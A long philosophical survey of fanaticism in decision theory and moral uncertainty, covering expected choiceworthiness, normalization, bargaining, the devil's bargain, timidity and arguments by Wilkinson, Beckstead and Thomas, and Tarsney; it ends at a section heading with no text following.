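# Fanaticism in expected value and moral uncertainty: when tiny probabilities of extreme stakes decide

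## Expected choiceworthiness and tiny credences in extreme moral theories

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the thesis that for every finite good and every positive probability, there is some other finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the original good for sure. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same thesis recklessness. Fanaticism follows from the most common rule for choosing under uncertainty, which ranks options by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. Some philosophers think this refutes the rule. Others have come to accept fanaticism because every way of avoiding it seems worse to them.

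The same problem arises when a person is unsure which moral view is right. She may be nearly sure of a modest view but still give a one-in-a-thousand chance to a view on which the same choice matters a hundred thousand times as much. If she averages over the two, weighted by her confidence in each, the view she barely believes will determine her choice.

### From expected value to fanaticism

A prospect is an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In an example from Baker (2024), *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, a fair coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected value is $50, so someone who maximizes expected dollars chooses it over a sure $49.

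If value has no upper bound, the proof of fanaticism takes two lines. V denotes value, x the sure outcome, and p the small probability.

1. Since value has no ceiling, some outcome y is more than 1/p times as good as x, so V(y) > V(x)/p.
2. Multiply both sides by p: p × V(y) > V(x). The small chance of y has the higher expected value.

If a year of happy life is always worth the same, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living a little more than 100 trillion years is better than 100 extra years for certain, even though whoever takes the gamble will almost surely die at once. A ceiling on value blocks the proof, because if nothing is more than n times as good as x, then a chance smaller than 1/n of any prize can't be better than x.

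Many decision theorists work with utility instead of value. Utility is the number a decision-maker attaches to an outcome when weighing risks, and it need not rise in proportion to the outcome's value. A cautious person might give $100 less than twice the utility of $49, so she can maximize expected utility by taking a sure $49 over a 50% chance of $100. Her utility is bounded if it has a maximum and a minimum that no outcome can exceed or fall below. An expected-utility maximizer with bounded utility is not fanatical, but boundedness has its own problems, which are part of the case for accepting fanaticism.

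### Averaging over moral theories

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask what someone should do who spreads her credence over several moral theories. They use the word choiceworthiness for the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. When the theories share a scale, their answer is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. With credences p₁ to pₙ in theories 1 to n, and CWᵢ for choiceworthiness on theory i, the agent picks the option A with the highest

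EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A).

The best argument for MEC comes from cases with lopsided stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a person who can seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. She has 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make holding back slightly wrong, and 49% credence that doing harm is much worse, which would make going ahead gravely wrong. Going ahead just because the first view is slightly more likely seems reckless, and MEC explains this by weighing how serious each possible wrong is as well as how likely.

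The feature that gives the right answer in that case gives a strange answer when the stakes are even more lopsided. Suppose an agent has 99.9% credence in a moderate theory on which option X is better than option Y by 10 units, and 0.1% credence in an extreme theory on which Y is better than X by 1,000,000 units. The moderate theory contributes 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 in favour of X, and the extreme theory contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 in favour of Y. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, she should therefore choose Y, although she is 99.9% sure that X is better. X would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if her credence in the extreme theory fell below about one in 100,000, and even higher stakes would lower this threshold further.

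This arithmetic assumes that a unit of choiceworthiness means the same on one theory as on another, which many philosophers deny. MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale of choiceworthiness that many theories share. This implies that every theory has an amplified version, with the same verdicts and the same reasons, on which everything matters k times as much. The report later discusses the problem this creates for MEC.

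### Infinite stakes

A low enough credence in an extreme theory keeps it from deciding a choice if its stakes are finite, but not if they are infinite. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues call Doug's Lie, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which no consequences could justify a lie. A natural way to represent that view is to give the lie a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞), which is minus infinity. It would still be minus infinity if Doug's credence in absolutism dropped to one in a trillion, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

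MacAskill and colleagues credit Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, with first raising the problem. The philosopher Jacob Ross was asking which ethical theories a person should accept as a basis for action, and he held that the answer depends on how much is at stake according to a theory as well as on how probable it is. That approach plainly favours theories with huge stakes. Ross had two answers. One was "to endorse the Pascalian conclusion, however counterintuitive it may seem at first". The other was to relocate the mistake. If anyone in this position deserves rational criticism, Ross argued, it is for having a positive, non-infinitesimal credence in so fanatical a theory to begin with; given the credence, acting on the theory is in order. (An infinitesimal is smaller than every positive real number.)

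MacAskill and colleagues reject both answers. If Doug has zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change his mind, yet he can easily imagine evidence that would, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. Infinitesimal credence requires a departure from standard probability theory, and it also looks overconfident about a view that, on some readings, Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held. Accepting the conclusion may not be possible either, because MEC may not yield one. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both of his options then carry some chance of infinite wrongness and some chance of infinite rightness. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so MEC cannot rank the options. This seems to me the more serious of the two objections, since it applies even to someone willing to accept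 MEC's counterintuitive conclusions.

They add two replies specific to absolutism. The first is that absolutism may only rank options, with no fact about how much worse a lie is than a death. The agent can then score each option by how many others each theory places above and below it, and weight the scores by credence, which avoids infinite values. The second is that choiceworthiness may have two levels, with the lower level only breaking ties on the upper. If Doug gives some credence to a version of utilitarianism on which saving lives also counts at the upper level, he should lie as long as that credence is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. That is the intuitive verdict, but it depends on one tiny credence offsetting another. If his credence in absolutism is 1%, a credence of about 0.01% in this version of utilitarianism is enough to decide what he should do.

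More recent work focuses on the agent's preferences rather than the theories. Horton and Ross's *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025) proposes that permissible options maximize expected utility relative to permissible preferences. Whether an agent may then refuse to follow the extreme theory depends on which preferences are permissible, and in particular on whether they may be bounded. To address "swamping," Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that the agent ask how strongly she would desire an option, supposing a theory were true. This helps only if her desires level off as the stakes grow.

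### Does the problem belong to decision theory?

*Moral Uncertainty* defends maximising expected choiceworthiness mainly by arguing that everyone faces the problem of fanaticism, because it also arises from empirical uncertainty. For example, a person should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter, or to future science that produces astronomical amounts of good. MacAskill and colleagues concede that nobody has a wholly satisfactory account of how to handle such possibilities, but they argue that the best account for empirical uncertainty will probably be the best for moral uncertainty too.

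Baker replies that the available solutions do not carry over to moral uncertainty. For example, a person may be able to bound her own utility, but she cannot bound the value assigned by every theory she finds credible. On total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before, without limit. If she invents a bounded version of the theory, she then has credence in both versions, and the unbounded one swamps the other.

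A subtler proposal doesn't change the moral theories but makes the agent cautious about choiceworthiness. She applies a bounded function to each choiceworthiness score and maximizes the expected value of the transformed scores. Baker tries U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small scores and levels off at 100. In the case of X and Y above, the moderate theory now adds about 9.96 to X's expected value and the extreme theory adds about 0.1 to Y's, so X wins by a wide margin. Baker thinks this response is plausible but finds two faults with it.

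The function nearly erases some differences in stakes that ought to count. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. The function converts both figures to roughly 100, so she follows the theory with the slightly higher credence and ignores a tenfold difference in stakes. A higher ceiling would fix this case but not similar cases with larger stakes.

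Baker also objects that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether caution about choiceworthiness is appropriate. Such a person has some credence in plain MEC and some in the bounded rule, and far more is at stake on plain MEC. Suppose they average again across the two rules, with only 1% credence in plain MEC. In the X and Y case, Y scores about 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 10.1 and X about 9.96, so the extreme theory wins again, this time at the level of decision rules. Baker does not claim that they must average at this level, since there is no settled theory of how to choose between decision rules. A defender could hold that people should simply follow the correct decision rule, whatever they believe about which one it is. But that fits awkwardly with insisting that people hedge between moral theories.

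Another proposal from decision theory is to ignore any possibility that one knows to be false, even if one's credence in it is above zero. That might deal with Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for a wallet. Moral theories are harder to dismiss. Baker points out that an amplified theory shares its verdicts and reasons with the original, so the usual evidence for or against a moral theory does not favour one over the other. Baker also argues that one cannot know an amplification to be false on the ground that it is fanatical, because one could easily have misjudged an amplification just below the threshold for fanaticism as fanatical too. This second argument looks weak, because the amplification below the threshold might still be false even though it is not fanatical.

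The argument from shared evidence is better, but it does not show that amplifications must outweigh everything else. An agent's credence can fall faster than the stakes rise. If she gives the version with stakes k times as high a credence proportional to 1/k³, the contributions add up to a finite total. MacAskill and colleagues treat how to spread credence over amplifications as part of ordinary moral theorizing, so they would have to show that such theorizing supports credences that fall that fast.

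### Rescaling the theories

Statistical normalization directly changes the stakes each theory assigns. MacAskill and colleagues developed it for theories that have no common unit, and Baker considers it as a cure for fanaticism. The version MacAskill and colleagues favour rescales each theory's scores so that their variance across the options is 1, without changing their average. This is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

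In the X and Y case, rescaling shrinks both the moderate theory's gap of 10 and the extreme theory's gap of 1,000,000 to 2. X then wins by 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 2 = 1.996. With only two options, every theory that is not indifferent between them has a rescaled gap of 2, so the agent chooses the option that is more likely to be right. Infinite scores need separate treatment because they have no finite variance to rescale.

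Baker objects that normalization discards what made MEC attractive. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what the rich owe to people in famines and Dudeism, a self-styled religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Surely she should put much more of her time and money into helping people than into bowling, but normalization gives the two outlooks equal influence. The same problem arises for the person choosing between doing and allowing harm. Because she has only two options, the view she gives 51% credence wins, and the grave wrong counts for no more than the slight one.

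Normalizing over a wider set of options would soften the objection a little, since a theory's important decisions would then keep more weight than its trivial ones. It would not help with Singer and Dudeism, which would still have equal influence overall. MacAskill and colleagues, however, tentatively prefer to normalize over the options available in the decision at hand.

### The argument from Harsanyi's theorem

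So far the trouble might seem to come from the common scale. Beckstead and Thomas have an argument that does without one. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every theory in which the agent has credence ranks prospects by expected utility, each with its own utility function uᵢ.
- The agent also ranks prospects by expected utility, with a utility function u.
- The agent respects unanimity. If one prospect is at least as good as another on every theory, she weakly prefers it, and if it is also strictly better on some theory, she strictly prefers it.

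In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a social planner should combine the preferences of individuals. Beckstead and Thomas put theories in the place of individuals. The theorem then gives

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, where every weight αᵢ is positive.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Each prospect has a list of expected utilities, one per theory. By unanimity, two prospects with the same list are equally good for the agent, so the utility she assigns to a prospect depends only on its list. Because she maximizes expected utility, her utility for a 50–50 mixture of two prospects must be halfway between her utilities for the two, so the dependence is linear. A prospect that is better on one theory and no worse on the others must also be better for her, so every theory's weight must be positive.

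Suppose now that u₁ is unbounded above. Then α₁u₁ is too, however small α₁ is, and so is u. The two-line proof from the start of the section therefore applies with u in place of V, and the agent is fanatical. The argument requires no particular size for the weights, no link between the weights and her credences, and no comparison between different theories' units. So the conclusion holds however she sets the scale, as long as she keeps it fixed.

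Beckstead and Thomas note that unanimity is most plausible when the agent's moral and empirical uncertainty are independent, so that the probabilities in a prospect stay the same whichever theory is true. They add that every theory must also count the payoffs as good, or at least limit how bad they are. Otherwise the unlimited value that one theory assigns to new lives, say, might cancel against the unlimited disvalue that another assigns to them. Such cancellation does not look like a dependable way to avoid fanaticism, since it requires the opposing terms to balance.

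Few people can honestly give zero credence to every theory with unbounded value, so anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to give up one of the argument's assumptions. Normalizing over the available options violates the second, because the weights change with each set of options and no single utility function represents the agent's choices. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can produce intransitive choices across different decisions. Baker's bounded rule violates the same assumption if the agent applies the function to a theory's score for a whole prospect, because the result is no longer linear in the probabilities.

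### My Favourite Theory and bargaining

My Favourite Theory is the rule of acting on the moral theory one finds most credible. A theory with 0.1% credence therefore has no influence, whatever its stakes. In its simple form, the rule violates unanimity. If a theory with 60% credence permits both options and a theory with 40% credence forbids one of them, the agent may choose either, even though only one of them risks wrongdoing. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, fix this by letting the next most credible theory break ties.

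A deeper difficulty is how to count theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, and so follows utilitarianism. She then notices that her credence in utilitarianism is split between two slightly different versions, at 30% each. The non-consequentialist view is now her favourite theory, the one she has most credence in, so her verdict changes. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if she is certain that she will never face a case where their prescriptions differ. But this rule divides theories so finely that someone who is 98% sure of prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the worse off matter more) may have that credence spread over 98 variants at 1% each. Utilitarianism, at 2%, would then be their favourite theory and would decide what they should do even when all 98 variants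 agree on a different choice.

The rule is also insensitive to stakes, so it gets the case of doing and allowing harm wrong. And it offers no protection if the favourite theory is itself fanatical, so a convinced total utilitarian who maximizes expected value stays as fanatical as before.

Bargaining keeps more of the original idea. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and asks what deal they would strike. One way to make this precise is to use John Nash's solution for bargaining between people. For each possible deal, the agent takes each theory's gain over what would happen without a deal, raises it to the power of her credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. She then chooses the deal with the largest product.

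Let the deal in the X and Y case be a lottery that gives Y with probability q and X otherwise, and suppose that without a deal neither theory gains anything. The product is

(10 × (1 − q))^0.999 × (1,000,000 × q)^0.001,

and it is largest at q = 0.001. The extreme theory gets a one-in-a-thousand chance of having its way, in line with its credence. Replacing the million with a trillion multiplies the whole product by a constant and leaves the best q where it was.

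Low-credence theories can still determine particular decisions. If the agent bargains over a thousand decisions at once, each worth 10 on the moderate theory, and only one of them matters on the extreme theory, the same calculation gives that decision entirely to the extreme theory. The moderate theory loses 10 out of 10,000. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who applied Nash's solution to moral uncertainty, concede that it is not completely immune from fanaticism. In this example, at least, the moderate theory's loss stays in proportion to credence and does not grow with the stakes.

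The Nash version drops one of Harsanyi's three assumptions, that the agent's own choices maximize expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them. In the Nash version, X alone and Y alone both score zero, because each leaves one theory with no gain, but a coin toss between them scores well above zero. The agent also needs an account of what happens when the delegates fail to agree, and a different account can change the deal. As with normalization, multiplying a theory's scores by a constant never affects the result, so the result cannot change merely because one moral view gives a choice enormous importance and another gives it hardly any.

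## The case for accepting fanaticism

Bargaining and normalization both avoid fanaticism by giving up expected utility. That might be reasonable if fanaticism followed only from expected utility, but several arguments for fanaticism don't use expected value or expected utility. They start from judgments about particular choices, and most people share those judgments, including people who find fanaticism absurd.

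### The devil's bargain

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. She makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of giving her 10^50,000 years of happy life.

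It is hard to say where she went wrong. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, she could have stopped after ten trades, with a probability above 0.99 of getting ten billion years. But the eleventh trade was as attractive as the tenth, since it offered 100 billion years instead of ten billion and again lowered the probability by only 0.1%. Her chance of surviving the night falls below one half at the 693rd trade, but nothing else distinguishes that trade from the ones just before and after it.

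The general argument runs as follows.

1. Take any finite good x for certain, and any small probability p.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability, say a drop of 0.1%.
3. Then there is a series of prospects that starts with x for certain, in which each prospect is better than the one before and slightly less likely to pay off. Enough steps bring the probability down to p. About 13,800 steps of 0.1% bring it down to one in a million.
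4. If A is better than B whenever a chain of improvements leads from B to A, the last prospect in the series is better than x for certain.

Since x and p could be anything, this is fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must reject step 2 or step 4. Rejecting step 2 means accepting timidity, the thesis that sometimes no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Rejecting step 4 means denying that "better than" is transitive.

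Timidity has to hold however strictly one reads "slight". This rules out the possibility that the probability falls towards some threshold in ever smaller steps and never crosses it. Once the probability is close to the threshold, one slight drop reaches it and another goes past it.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity and are not inclined to do it. If each ticket is better than the one before, but the first is better than the last, then every ticket is worse than some other ticket, and the dying woman cannot use her ranking to decide which to keep. Some philosophers accept such rankings because of similar arguments that trade the quality of a life against its length. But quality is hard to measure and could have a hidden threshold, whereas probability is just a number between 0 and 1, with no natural line between high and low.

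### Ways to be timid

The simplest way to resist the devil's bargain is to put a ceiling on value, which is what timidity amounts to for someone who maximizes expected value. A ceiling is plausible for some goods, since extra years of life perhaps eventually add very little to how well one person's life goes. It is less plausible for the number of people saved, because the millionth person has as much to lose as the first. The devil could also base his bargain on years of suffering, and resisting that version requires a floor on value as well. But a further year of agony does not seem to matter less because many came before it.

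Another way is to let value grow without limit but cap utility, which amounts to extreme risk aversion. Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough. If a person's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, she prefers saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. But square roots have no upper limit, so she still prefers a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion people to saving one person for certain.

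Risk aversion does even less to prevent fanaticism in the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, which separates attitudes to risk from utility. A payoff y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, scores r(p) × u(y), where u is utility and the function r expresses the person's caution. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but the gamble still beats a sure payoff if its prize has more than a trillion times the utility. Caution alone therefore produces timidity only if r gives some positive probabilities a weight of zero.

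That exception leads to small-probability discounting. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, but this can mean ignoring every possible outcome. Suppose a random process will give someone between zero and one extra year of life, with every exact length equally likely. Each exact length has probability zero, so she would have to ignore all of them. She could also have to ignore a 50% chance of ten happy years, because those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability.

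Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by discounting the extremes of a prospect. With a threshold of ε, the agent sets aside any payoff so good that her chance of doing at least that well is below ε, and any payoff so bad that her chance of doing at least that badly is below ε. She ranks prospects by the expected value of what remains and uses the extremes only to break ties.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that real agents cannot calculate with perfect precision, so if they may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they should also be free to ignore outcomes with probability very close to zero. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that the same reasoning applies to any threshold ε. If people may ignore outcomes with probability below ε, then with a margin for error they may ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. Smith seems to prefer a threshold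 that varies from prospect to prospect, which doesn't rule out fanaticism.

### The costs of timidity

Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would take someone almost to her ceiling. A fair coin decides between the outcomes of two prospects, in a case from Beckstead and Thomas:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

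Going from 10^10 years to 10^80 adds almost nothing to her utility, so the extra second of misery outweighs it, and she must choose A. This case involves no tiny probabilities. A ceiling low enough to stop her gambling on one chance in 10^21 also distorts her choices at even odds.

Discounting the extremes gives the sensible answer here, because neither side of the coin is improbable. But under this rule, creating 10^80 lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. The rule also permits gambles that look just like the ones it forbids. With a threshold of 0.00001, it ranks a 0.000011 chance of some vast payoff above any sure good, and hardly anyone who objects to a 0.00001 chance would accept a 0.000011 chance.

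Beckstead and Thomas use an example to answer the defence of timidity that a slight drop in the probability of a huge payoff is a serious loss in its own right. Suppose a rescue saves 1,000 people with probability 0.1, and a timid theory ranks this at least as high as saving any number of people with probability 0.099. Now suppose the rescue is changed so that it saves 10,000 people if it works properly, but has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 people when it fails. This is clearly an improvement. The next change keeps the failure rate the same but raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, the rescue saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If each change was an improvement, this prospect is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong. A defender of the theory must say that, at some point, saving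 one fewer person in the event of failure outweighed saving ten times as many in the event of success, even though success was 99 times as likely as failure.

Timidity also makes choices depend on distant places. Suppose that n good lives will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone here does. Option B creates n lives in this galaxy with a much smaller probability q, and only in circumstances where the distant lives don't exist. Option C creates N lives here with probability p, in the circumstances where they do. Let N be a trillion times n, and p more than a trillion times q. Counting both galaxies, the numbers of lives are:

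| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option | n | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | n | n | 0 |
| Option C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

C offers a trillion times as many new lives as B, with more than a trillion times the chance. But in terms of total lives, B gives n with probability p + q, and C gives n + N with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity implies that in some case of this kind the extra lives cannot make up for the lower probability, so C is no better than B. Yet C would obviously be better if the other galaxy were certain to stay empty. This seems to me the worst consequence of timidity, because every form of timidity implies it.

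An upper bound on utility doesn't stop tiny probabilities from deciding choices either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, total utility is already near the bound, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. Someone who accepts bounded utility may therefore have to choose the policy that will almost certainly help nobody.

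### Trade-offs and scale

Wilkinson defends fanaticism for moral choices in particular. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and that the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested might one day support computation. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that donating to this research, and only that, would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism concerns finite payoffs, but it also favors the research here, because it implies that the same chance of some finite number of blissful lives would be better than preventing the death, and a chance of infinitely many is better still.

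Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the bednets, but he doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to be wary of intuitions about rare events, though they don't show which way those intuitions err in Dyson's Wager.

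Wilkinson's first positive argument uses the devil's bargain with lives in place of years. Its premise, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed proportion by which the probability of any payoff can be reduced and a larger payoff can make up for it. Together with transitivity, this implies fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to deny the premise than to accept the conclusion. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) likewise allow an opponent of fanaticism to deny that a bigger reward can always make up for a little extra risk. Even so, Wilkinson's argument means that opponents of fanaticism can no longer claim that intuition is entirely on their side.

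His next premise is Scale Independence: if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some sure good v and some probability ε, an ε chance of a payoff is never better than v, however large the payoff. There are two possibilities for smaller sure goods.

- An ε chance of some large payoff is better than a smaller sure good v′. Multiply the payoffs on both sides until v′ becomes at least as large as v. The long shot is now no better than the sure good, although the two prospects have kept the same structure. This violates Scale Independence.
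- An ε chance of any payoff, however large, is no better than any sure good, however trivial. Now run through the probabilities from ε up to 1 in minute steps. Somewhere there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any positive payoff at the higher one. Saving 10^100 people would then be no better than giving someone a moment's pleasure with an imperceptibly higher probability.

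The second possibility is the jump that small-probability discounting produces at its threshold. Bounded utility leads to the first, so most opponents of fanaticism will ask why they should accept Scale Independence. Wilkinson answers that value has no natural unit. It is arbitrary whether we write the values of two outcomes as 1 and 2 or as 500 and 1,000, so a rule for ranking prospects shouldn't depend on that choice.

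This is less convincing than it looks. Changing the unit only changes how the stakes are described, but multiplying the number of lives by 500 changes the stakes themselves. A believer in bounded utility can use any unit she likes and still say that a choice about a thousand lives calls for more caution than a choice about two. But she needs some reason to become more cautious at one number of lives rather than another, and a theory that only adds up value doesn't give her one. Bottomley and Williamson have some sympathy with this sort of caution. In their earlier paper, *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), they fault both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory for leaving no room for attitudes to risk that depend on the stakes.

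### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's remaining arguments adapt an old objection to averageism, the view that a world is better when the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is higher. Under averageism, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. Totalism, which adds up wellbeing, avoids this result because the Egyptians contribute the same amount to the total whatever anyone does now.

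But a totalist who rejects fanaticism may still need to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. She ranks whole worlds, so every outcome she compares includes the value of the distant past. If her utility is bounded, a very good past brings the world closer to the upper bound and can change which of her options is better. She can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, which holds that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking.

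Background Independence is enough only if she knows how good the past was. If she is uncertain how much value the world contains apart from what her choice affects (background uncertainty), Wilkinson relies on stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that the dominant prospect is better.

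Suppose someone thinks an ε chance of a vast payoff V is no better than a sure good v. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, but this can change once the unknown value of ancient Egypt is added to both. The sure good lifts the total over a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by v or less. The long shot does so if it pays off and the shortfall is at most V. When the background uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely to make the difference at every level, so it dominates. The uncertainty could follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. For a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a vast number, the curve is wide enough if its middle half spans 2,000 lives. She must then prefer the long shot solely because she is uncertain about Egypt.

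Wilkinson grants that she may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a wide spread. He therefore moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilization, a contemporary of ancient Egypt about which archaeologists know less. Suppose years of research would tell her exactly how much value its history contained. Background Independence implies that, whatever she found, she would then judge the long shot no better than the sure good. She already knows this, yet she must prefer the long shot until she does the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. But fanatics have to be careful with this argument, because St Petersburg gambles, whose possible payoffs have no upper limit, lead them into similar reversals.

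Wilkinson assumes totalism throughout, but his arguments don't all depend on it equally. An averageist can run the trade-off argument with higher and higher averages. Scale Independence draws more support from totalism, on which each extra life adds the same value however many lives there are already. The arguments about Egypt and the Indus Valley depend on totalism most, because they require the past to affect how present options compare. For averageists, Wilkinson replaces the past with a gift of unknown value that everyone in the world will receive, and he concedes that this makes the Egyptology objection somewhat weaker. Someone could also avoid the arguments about the past by caring only about the difference her choice makes. Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea and cite objections to it by Hilary Greaves and colleagues.

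### The argument from Anteriority

The philosopher Christian Tarsney denies that rationality requires fanaticism, but he thinks a different argument makes the best case for it. Like the argument from Harsanyi's theorem, it derives an overall ranking from separate points of view, here those of people rather than moral theories. Its main premise, Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of existing and of each level of wellbeing. It also assumes transitivity and two other premises. One is that adding enough people with good enough lives can make any outcome better than any other. The other, Superdominance, is that a prospect is better than its rival if every one of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the rival.

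Suppose we can have either a good world for certain or a one-in-a-thousand chance of something enormous, with a bad world otherwise. Suppose also that adding a million happy people to the bad world would make it better than the good one. Now consider a lottery with a thousand equally likely outcomes, each of which is the bad world plus a different million happy people. Every outcome is better than the good world, so by Superdominance the lottery is better than the good world.

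We can rearrange the lottery so that all thousand groups exist together under the first result and none exists under any other. Each person still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, with the same wellbeing as before. By Anteriority, the new lottery is as good as the old one. So a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion extra happy people, with the bad world otherwise, is better than getting the good world for certain. With more groups, the same argument works for any probability, however small.

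This argument doesn't need totalism. Even someone who thinks each additional life adds less value than the one before can accept the premise about adding people, as long as adding enough people can always make up the difference. People who think no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering will reject that premise.

However, the premises contradict one another if prospects can have infinitely many possible outcomes and adding enough people with bad enough lives can make any outcome worse than any other. An example starts with an ordinary world and a series of possible results with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the first prospect, one group of people has good lives under the first result and bad lives under all later ones. A second group exists only from the second result onwards. Its members have good lives under the second result and bad lives under all later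 ones, and their good lives are good and numerous enough to outweigh the first group's bad lives. Further groups follow the same pattern without end, so every possible outcome is better than the ordinary world.

The second prospect swaps good lives and bad lives throughout, with the numbers chosen so that every possible outcome is worse than the ordinary world. By Superdominance, the first prospect is better. But a group's good result is as likely as all its later results combined, since 1/2 = 1/4 + 1/8 + …, and the same holds at every later stage. So each person has the same chances under both prospects, and by Anteriority the two are equally good.

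A fanatic can restrict Anteriority or Superdominance to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The argument for fanaticism used only such prospects, and many plausible principles fail in infinite cases. Kowalczyk tries to answer the related problem of infinitely many possible people, and defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases. He argues that this limited form is compatible with some kinds of risk aversion and small-probability discounting.

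Tarsney doubts that there is still much support for a restricted Anteriority, because the reason for believing Anteriority was that prospects should be compared from each person's point of view, and that reason doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. He thinks the mistake is to assume there is a morally important fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another.

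He also gives a finite case against Anteriority. A black hole will destroy life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two starship designs. The first design works only if one theory of physics is true, the second works only if another is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. If the second is true, humanity is probably alone. Every individual's chances are the same whichever ship humanity builds. Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to prefer the second design, because it makes a universe without lasting intelligent life much less likely.

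A fanatic will say that this preference is just aversion to risk about the world as a whole, which is what the two sides disagree about. That is fair, but it also counts against using Anteriority as a neutral starting point. Anyone who accepts Anteriority has already agreed that it makes no difference whether a thousand groups of people each exist in a different possible future or all exist together in a single improbable one.

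## The case against fanaticism and Tarsney's use of stochastic dominance

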